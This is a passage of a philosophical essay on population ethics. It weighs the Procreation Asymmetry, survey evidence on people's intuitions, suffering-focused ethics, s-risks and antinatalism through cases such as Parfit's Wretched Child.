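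Variabilism also fails in the choice between the children whose lives would be worth 60 and 90. If the couple have the less happy child, she loses nothing, and the happier child's loss does not count because she never exists. Variabilism therefore gives them no reason to prefer the happier child.

### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick thinks that other philosophers are wrong to treat well-being as something we should produce as much of as possible. On his view, our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existing, much as our reasons to keep promises are conditional on our making them. So we have a reason to make sure that if we create someone, their life is worth living. Conceiving the Wretched Child violates this condition, while not having the Happy Child satisfies it.

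Frick's account has the same form as Narveson's duties, but it allows parents to have a child whose life is merely good, because it requires only that her life be worth living. Her 80 units of good help meet this requirement, so they can cancel the bad in her life without being a reason to create her.

But the children worth 60 and 90 would both satisfy this condition. Frick therefore adds a selection requirement, under which people who are going to create one person or another should choose the one who better meets the standard. Similarly, an employer may have no duty to hire anyone, but if she hires someone, she should choose the better candidate.

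Now suppose that the couple could also have no child. If their only other option were the child whose life would be worth 60, it would be permissible to have her. Once they can also have the child whose life would be worth 90, having the less happy child seems to become wrong, although having no child remains permissible. This conflicts with the principle that how two options compare should not depend on what other options are available. Frick rejects a version of that principle.

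Other moral choices have this structure. Suppose I could enter a burning building at great risk to myself and save either one person or two. I may stay outside, but if I go in, I should not save only one when I could save both just as easily. The comparison only partly helps Frick, because I have a reason to save even one person and may stay outside only because the risk is so great. On his view, the couple have no reason to create either child, so he still has to explain why a difference in happiness matters so much once they have decided to create one of them. Of the views that keep the strict Asymmetry, his still gives the best answers in all three cases.

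### The weaker asymmetry

McMahan considered whether the Asymmetry might follow from the common belief that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them. But this belief, like Parfit's suggestion of giving suffering extra weight, still leaves us some reason to benefit others. It therefore supports only what McMahan calls the Weak Asymmetry, which implies that the Happy Child's parents have some reason to have her.

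In 2009 he found this hard to accept, because if each happy life gives us some reason to create it, the reason to create enough happy people would outweigh the reason to save one person's life. He suggested that only the strict Asymmetry might fit our strongest intuitions, though he saw little prospect of justifying it.

By 2024 McMahan had come to think the weaker view the most plausible one available. He ranked four reasons concerning harms and benefits of equal size, from strongest to weakest:

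1. The reason not to harm someone who will exist whatever we do.
2. The reason not to create someone whose life would contain the harm.
3. The reason to benefit someone who will exist whatever we do.
4. The reason to create someone whose life would contain the benefit.

He thinks the second reason is about as strong as the first, because pain is bad for the person who feels it whether or not they could have existed without it. But he thinks the fourth is weaker than the third, because withholding a benefit from someone who exists anyway leaves that person worse off, while not creating someone leaves nobody worse off.

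This view can deal with both the Wretched Child and the non-identity problem. McMahan gives an example like Parfit's, in which a woman's child will have almost no sense of smell, and so will enjoy food less, unless she takes a medicine for six weeks before conceiving. On this view, she has a reason to wait, because the later child's life would contain more good. The drawback is that she also has a reason to have a happy child rather than none.

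McMahan acknowledges that this creates a puzzle. Many people who accept both reasons think the reason to choose a happier child is stronger than the reason to have a happy child at all. Yet choosing the child whose life is worth 90 over the one whose life is worth 60 adds only 30, whereas having the second child instead of nobody adds 60.

If goods also count for less when they cancel bads, there is a further problem. Suppose they count for half. A life with 30 units of good and 20 of bad is worth living, but the good now cancels only 15 of the bad, leaving 5 units that count against creating it. The reason not to create twenty-one such people would have a strength of 105, which is stronger than the reason not to create one person whose life contained 100 units of bad and nothing good. Gustaf Arrhenius calls results like this a Sadistic Conclusion. McMahan thinks his view may not really imply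 it, but he defends that claim elsewhere.

He also offers little explanation of why the lack of a comparison should greatly weaken the reason to benefit but only slightly weaken the reason not to harm. His 2009 objection to the Asymmetry therefore has some force against his later view, though on this weaker view goods do at least count in favour of a life.

### Does common sense support the Asymmetry?

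Unlike most philosophers who reject the Asymmetry, Chappell denies that it is intuitive. He thinks people confuse it with the belief that nobody has to have children, which we can explain by how demanding pregnancy and parenthood are. Similarly, we do not have to give everything we own to the poor, but nobody infers that helping the poor has no value. Not having a child who would be miserable, by contrast, normally requires very little sacrifice, since no decent person would want to have one.

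Chappell thinks a duty to have a child would intrude too far into a couple's lives, even if they wanted a child anyway and would not find parenthood a burden. He compares it to a duty to have sex, which would be objectionable even for someone who was about to have sex willingly.

To remove these complications, Chappell imagines that a colony of flourishing people will appear in a distant, unreachable realm unless we pick and eat a particular apple. He thinks we clearly have a reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would probably be wrong.

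The example is persuasive, but it involves a whole colony. We may want a flourishing society to exist somewhere without thinking that there is a reason to bring about each additional happy person. Frick argues that defenders of the Asymmetry can value the long-term survival of humanity in this way. A fairer test would involve one happy hermit who will appear in a realm that already has billions of people. There still seems to be some reason to leave the apple, but it is much less obvious that eating it would be wrong.

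Earl defends the Asymmetry differently, by considering what follows if we drop it. We would sometimes have to create a happy person rather than prevent an existing person from suffering. We would also be ignoring a relevant moral reason whenever we decided against having a child without considering how happy that child would have been, yet most of us have done this many times without any apparent failure of virtue.

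The point about existing people is a serious difficulty, though anyone who gives much greater weight to their suffering can make such cases rare. The point about virtue is less convincing, because nobody can consider every weak reason, and I do not show bad character by failing to think about each charity I could have supported today.

Frick also cites Broome's observation about road safety. Safer roads save people who will have descendants, and the descendants' total well-being will far exceed that of the people saved. Yet nobody includes the descendants when estimating the value of safer roads. This suggests that we do not treat additional happy lives as benefits, although officials might also leave the descendants out because they are unsure whether a larger population would be good for everyone else.

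### What surveys have found

McMahan writes that most people, or at least most secular people in the West, accept the Asymmetry. The available surveys do not support this. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and to rate how much better or worse it would be with one more person, who would be either extremely happy or extremely unhappy. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant equally good, the average rating was 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy one. On average, then, participants thought that adding the happy person made the world better by about as much as adding the unhappy person made it worse.

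Each participant had answered both questions, which might have encouraged matching answers. In a further study with 369 Americans, Caviola and colleagues therefore asked each person only one question. Adding a happy person to an empty world scored 5.64 and adding an unhappy person scored 2.38. In a world that already had ten billion neutral people, the scores were 4.74 and 3.14. Again, the two judgments did not differ significantly in strength. Fewer than 2 per cent of participants said that the question made no sense or that they did not know.

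These questions were about whether the world would be better, and someone can think the Happy Child would improve the world without thinking her parents have a duty to have her. The results therefore do not count against Earl, who denies only that her happiness could give them such a duty. They are more of a problem for Frick, who also holds that creating a happy person does not make the world better.

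The economist Dean Spears (2019) had earlier surveyed people about a case closer to the parents' decision, in which a couple were considering another child. Caviola and colleagues report that nearly 75 per cent thought both the child's possible happiness and the child's possible suffering were morally relevant to the decision. Only 15 per cent thought the suffering was relevant and the happiness was not.

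People seem less keen on adding happy lives when there are already very many. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 Americans to choose between two civilisations, one ten times as large as the other, with everyone in both either happy or unhappy. When the people were happy, participants preferred 10,000 to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When the people were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilisation at every size, and more strongly as the numbers grew. Some participants mentioned overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled it out, so part of this difference may not reflect how they valued the lives themselves.

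The Unjournal commissioned two expert evaluations of this research, and David Reinstein, writing for it, called the research a strong start that needs follow-up. Participants also gave answers that almost no philosopher would accept, which is one reason for caution. They tended to prefer a population with 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable and another 1,000 suffering almost as badly to a population with only the first 1,000, apparently because the average was slightly better. But when Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms about adding unhappy people to an even unhappier population, participants said it would be bad. Few of us would conclude from their preference for the larger population that it could be good to create the Wretched Child, so we should be equally slow to conclude from their other answers that the Happy Child's parents have a reason to have her.

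## From one child to the whole future: suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

In Parfit's example, the woman has nothing to gain from having the Wretched Child. Suppose instead that she and her partner would enjoy raising him so much that their happiness exceeded his suffering. Hardly anyone thinks this would make it right to have him, and some philosophers have concluded that suffering matters more than happiness.

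That conclusion belongs to suffering-focused ethics, the name Knutsson and Vinding use in a 2024 introduction for moral views that give a foremost priority to reducing suffering. Some of these views also value happiness, while others hold that things are good only as ways of reducing what is bad.

### Rozas's second Wretched Child

In *Two Asymmetries in Population and General Normative Ethics*, Mat Rozas (2021) described a couple who would be slightly worse off if they had a happy child, and another couple who would be better off if they had a wretched one. In the first version, the wretched child would suffer more than his parents would gain. In The Wretched Child 2, Rozas raised the parents' gain until it exceeded the child's suffering.

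Suppose the parents would gain 60 units of wellbeing between them and the child's life would be worth minus 50. On the Total View, his birth would make the world better by 10, which is very hard to believe. If suffering counts more than 1.2 times as much as happiness, his suffering outweighs their gain, and his birth makes the world worse.

Rozas concluded that we should accept the value asymmetry, the claim that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. On what he calls weighted views, happiness still counts for something. On lexical views, no amount of happiness can make up for certain amounts of suffering. On the most extreme lexical views, we have reasons to reduce suffering but none to promote happiness.

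Whatever fixed weight we give suffering, a large enough gain to the parents will justify having the child. If they would gain 600, for example, suffering has to count more than 12 times as much as happiness to outweigh it. To rule out having the child however large the gain, Rozas needs a lexical view, at least for suffering as bad as this child's. He recognised that the strictest version goes too far, since it implies that an eternity in heaven would not make up for a mild headache.

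The parents' role in the case may also distort our judgment. Suppose they already have a daughter whose life is worth 100, and they could gain 60 by doing something that reduced it to 50. The total would rise by 10 and she would still have a good life, but most people would think this a shameful way to treat her. Our objection to The Wretched Child 2 may therefore be that the parents would be harming a child for their own pleasure, which can be wrong even when the only harm is lost happiness.

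Rozas also supported the value asymmetry by pointing out that many people think it more important to relieve a heavy burden than to improve the life of someone already doing well. But giving priority to whoever is worse off would also explain this view. He also observed that we get used to pleasures but not to harms, so money spent on pleasure achieves less and less. That is a reason to spend the money on relieving suffering even if equal amounts of pleasure and suffering matter equally.

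### Testing the inference

Magnus Vinding wrote in *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* that if we accept the Asymmetry, we seem to agree that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, "at least in the context of the creation of new lives". The qualification is important because McMahan's complainants and Frick's conditional reasons explain why creating people is special without making suffering count for more elsewhere. The Asymmetry therefore does not entail the value asymmetry, since someone who accepts either explanation could still think that 21 units of pleasure make up for 20 units of pain in the life of a person who already exists.

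The value asymmetry does not entail the Asymmetry either. Parfit made this point in 1984, and Krister Bykvist pressed it against Rozas in *Comments on Rozas* (2021) with the example of a child who would be happy all her life. Rozas had already argued that such children are unrealistic, and that in the real world a happy child's birth would probably bring more suffering than her happiness could make up for. Bykvist answered that Rozas's own cases are unrealistic too, because they assume that a birth affects only the parents and the child.

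Rozas also mentioned theories that permit us to create happiness without requiring it, for instance because the world is already good enough. Bykvist thought the value asymmetry makes little or no difference in these theories, since they would give the same permission if happiness and suffering counted equally.

Even in Rozas's version of the Happy Child, where the parents lose something, extra weight on suffering may not help. Suppose the parents would lose 5 and the child's life would be worth 60. If their loss consists of suffering, it would have to count more than 12 times as much as her happiness to outweigh it. If they would only be less happy, extra weight on suffering makes no difference. If happiness gives no reasons at all, the parents have no reason to have her. But then, unless happiness can still cancel suffering, there is also a reason not to have the child whose life contains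 80 units of good and 20 of bad.

Rozas thought the value asymmetry was needed partly because he believed narrow person-affecting views must side with the parents in both Wretched Child cases. He argued that if such a view counts the interests of a possible child who would be wretched, it should also count those of a possible child who would be happy. This is a fair criticism of views on which only people who already exist matter. But Parfit's Narrow Principle counts what is bad for anyone who exists in the outcome, and the Wretched Child's life would be bad for him.

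In The Wretched Child 2, that principle counts against both choices, because having the child is bad for him by 50 and not having him is worse for his parents by 60. It provides no way to weigh these against each other. If we compare people's complaints one at a time, as Scanlon's theory suggests, the child's complaint of 50 is stronger than each parent's complaint of 30, even if we give suffering no extra weight. But if a single mother gained all 60, we would need some other reason to consider her complaint weaker than the child's, perhaps that she wants a benefit at her child's expense.

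### Two planets

In *The case for suffering-focused ethics* (Foundational Research Institute, 2016), Lukas Gloor asks us to choose between two planets. On one, we could help 1,000 miserable beings to live happily. The other is empty, and we could create a million happy beings there. Gloor expects many people to help the miserable ones. He then asks whether it would be better for 1,000 happy beings to become miserable, or for them to stay happy if that meant creating a million new miserable beings. He thinks the first is obviously better, and infers that we care equally about the suffering of existing and potential beings but give priority to the happiness of existing ones.

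If, for illustration, every happy life is worth 50 and every miserable one minus 50, helping the 1,000 miserable beings adds 100,000, while creating a million happy ones adds 50 million. Anyone who chooses to help must therefore count the happiness of new beings at less than one five-hundredth of its full value, or reject adding up value this way. But in the reversed case, it would be better to let the 1,000 become miserable even if the new beings' suffering counted for only a hundredth as much as theirs. The two planets are therefore good evidence that people care much less about creating happiness than about helping those who exist, but poor evidence that they care equally about existing and potential suffering.

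William MacAskill, by contrast, argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that creating happy people is good. He thought that any argument that creating a life of suffering is bad would also be a good argument that creating a flourishing life is good. Vinding criticises this claim in an essay in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), pointing out that someone can hold that suffering is a problem for whoever feels it, while the absence of happiness is no problem if nobody exists to miss it. MacAskill also imagined happy children who go on to live rewarding lives, and found it intuitive that their existence makes the world better. Vinding replies that these children already exist, and most defenders of the Asymmetry agree that it is good for their happiness to continue.

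Vinding's more important complaint is that MacAskill did not ask whether happy lives can make up for wretched ones. We might agree that the Happy Child would improve the world and still deny that any number of Happy Children could make up for one Wretched Child. The Total View implies that they could. It also implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, discusses at length. On this view, a billion people with wonderful lives worth 100 each would be a worse population than a billion people with hellish lives worth minus 100 each, together with 201 billion people whose lives are worth 1 each.

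Gloor gives a reason to doubt that happiness in one life can make up for suffering in another. Someone at the beach may think a swim is worth a painful walk across hot sand. But a hypothetical computer that creates experiences could use a tenth of its capacity to create moments of walking on hot sand and the rest to create moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. It is much less clear that the swimming makes the burning worthwhile when whoever burns never gets to swim. The Wretched Child is in that position, however many other people are happy. On the other hand, we let people drive for pleasure although we know some of them will maim strangers, and few of us think this must stop.

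### S-risks

An s-risk is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, Knutsson (2025) takes this definition from Tobias Baumann and notes that futures that mix happiness and suffering generally count. Parfit's population, spread over many planets with one wretched person in every ten billion, would therefore count if it were large enough.

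The argument from the Wretched Child to prioritizing s-risks needs several more premises. One is that a wretched life is no less bad when many others already exist, as Parfit argued with his two Hells. Another is that the future could contain vastly more wretched lives than the present. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* suggests that populations could become astronomically large if people, or digital copies of human minds, settle space. It acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer.

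*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI risks, adds that future civilisations might accidentally create suffering beings in detailed simulations of evolution. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a trillion humans within ten years of the first digital mind. Respondents disagreed about whether those minds would have good lives on balance.

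The risk must also be likely enough to deserve attention. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible we should not ignore s-risks* argues that astronomical suffering could come about in many independent ways, including factory farming on a cosmic scale and oppressive governments that nobody can remove. Ten independent routes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, would together give a chance of about one in a hundred. But those probabilities are guesses, and a wonderful future might also come about in many ways.

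Finally, we need a view about how happy lives weigh against wretched ones. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the future will contain a trillion happy people, a 9 per cent chance that it will be empty, and a 1 per cent chance that it will contain a trillion wretched people. Halving the chance of an empty future and making the happy one more likely would add 45 billion happy lives on average. Halving the chance of the wretched future and making an empty one more likely would prevent 5 billion wretched lives on average. If a happy life is as good as a wretched one is bad, the first change is nine times as valuable as the second.

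On these figures, s-risks take priority only if they are much easier to reduce, if suffering counts more than nine times as much as happiness, or if creating happy lives has little or no value. The strict Asymmetry supports the last condition without giving suffering extra weight, though we would still have to consider the people who would die in an extinction. One can therefore defend prioritizing s-risks without Rozas's inference.

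The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* claims that the public's views, on average, support this priority too. Caviola and colleagues' participants typically wanted about three happy people for each unhappy one, a ratio too low to support the priority. In a pilot study that asked people about pushing a button to create a new world, the median was a hundred to one, which would be more than high enough. It is hard to rely on either figure when a difference in wording changes the answer so much.

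Knutsson's argument does not require an exact weight. He thinks we may drive a little less carefully to get an injured person to hospital, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense. Exposing people to extreme suffering is especially hard to justify when they have not consented and only others stand to gain. He argues that efforts to fill space with happy people would do this, because the people who would suffer if things went badly are not the people who would be happy if things went well.

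This makes the case worse than that of ordinary parents, whose child might have a wretched life but also has a good chance of a happy one. Knutsson concludes that we should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that do not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. This condition is demanding, because almost anything that helps humanity survive also keeps a terrible future possible.

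### The empty world

Thomas Hurka raised the main objection to such views in 2010. He imagined a world in which billions of people are ecstatically happy and one person briefly has a toothache. Negative utilitarians, who hold that our only duty is to minimise suffering, would have to create nothing rather than this world, and Hurka called that absurd.

Many suffering-focused views avoid this result by giving absolute priority only to severe suffering. But they still reach it if a Wretched Child replaces the person with the toothache. Knutsson recommends a theory by Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain. On this theory, an empty world is better than a world with one wretched life and any number of wonderful ones.

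Knutsson and Vinding defend this judgment. They see nothing wrong with empty space, but they think someone in unbearable agony can reasonably reject the claim that other people's happiness makes the outcome acceptable. When a victim cannot form such a judgment, as the Wretched Child cannot, they still consider the lack of consent a serious problem. This explains why the child has a complaint, but it is harder to see why his complaint should always settle whether the outcome is acceptable.

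They also reply that rival theories have worse implications. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions*, Vinding imagines a vast population in which everyone enjoys 100 units of pleasure at all times, except for one brief moment at 99. Total utilitarianism implies that creating some people in hell would be good if it raised everyone else's pleasure to 100 for that moment. If a life in hell is worth minus one million, and each happy person gains one unit, just over a million happy people are enough to justify creating that life. This is a strong reply to total utilitarians. It has less force against someone who thinks billions of wonderful lives can make up for a wretched one, but tiny increases in pleasure cannot.

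Knutsson and Vinding also reply that nobody can simply create a near-paradise, and that real attempts would carry serious risks and use resources that could relieve suffering now. That is a good reason for caution about policy, but anyone who relies on The Wretched Child 2 has already accepted that unrealistic cases can test a moral theory.

Preferring to create nothing also does not commit anyone to destroying an existing world. Many suffering-focused views include rights against killing, or count death as bad for the person who dies. Negative utilitarians who care only about total suffering have a harder time explaining why they should not kill everyone painlessly. Knutsson and Vinding point out that total utilitarians have a similar problem if they could kill everyone and create happier beings instead.

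### Having children

If happy lives cannot make up for wretched ones, ordinary parents also seem to do wrong by having children. In *The Unthinkable Conclusion*, Matti Häyry (2024) imagines Responsible Reproducers, who take every precaution and whose children have lives well worth living. Given enough time, he thinks, each of their family lines will still produce someone whose life is not worth living. Parfit held that we can benefit people in the distant future if they would not have existed without our acts, and Häyry infers that we can harm them in the same way. If we also may not sacrifice a few people for the benefit of many, it is always wrong to have children, a view called antinatalism.

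The claim about family lines is plausible, but a couple who remained childless would mostly change who suffers. Suppose one life in ten thousand is wretched, and every descendant of a couple has two children. After sixteen generations the couple will have had 131,070 descendants, about 13 of them with wretched lives. But if the couple had remained childless, most of the people who married into the family would have married others and had children with them. In a population of stable size, the couple's decision would remove about two people from each generation, or 32 in all, so it would have only about a one in 300 chance of reducing the number of wretched lives.

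Häyry's argument therefore works better against humanity's decision to continue than against one couple's decision to have a child. Even then, it needs the premise about sacrifice, and Häyry says Parfit's view on that premise is not entirely clear. Parfit found it absurd that a population with ten billion fortunate people for each wretched one could be worse than nobody existing, which suggests he would have rejected the premise. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, agrees with McMahan that antinatalism is highly implausible when a child would be happy and nobody else would be worse off.

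Most writers on s-risks do not campaign against having children either, mainly for practical reasons. Vinding (2015) argues in *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering* that people who want to minimise suffering must stay involved in the world, because if they alone stopped having children, everyone else would still shape the future.

Vinding returned to the question in *Antinatalism and reducing suffering* (Vinding 2021, revised). He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if discouraging births were also the best way to reduce suffering for all sentient beings. An additional person may cause animals to suffer, but may also reduce wild habitat, where many animals suffer and die young. Nobody knows how these effects balance, so fewer human births might not mean less suffering. His stronger point is that we could try to influence the long-term future in a vast number of ways, and measures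 aimed more directly at the worst outcomes would probably achieve much more than discouraging births. He recommends encouraging concern for suffering in general and reducing the risk of future conflicts, which he considers one of the main ways the worst outcomes might come about.
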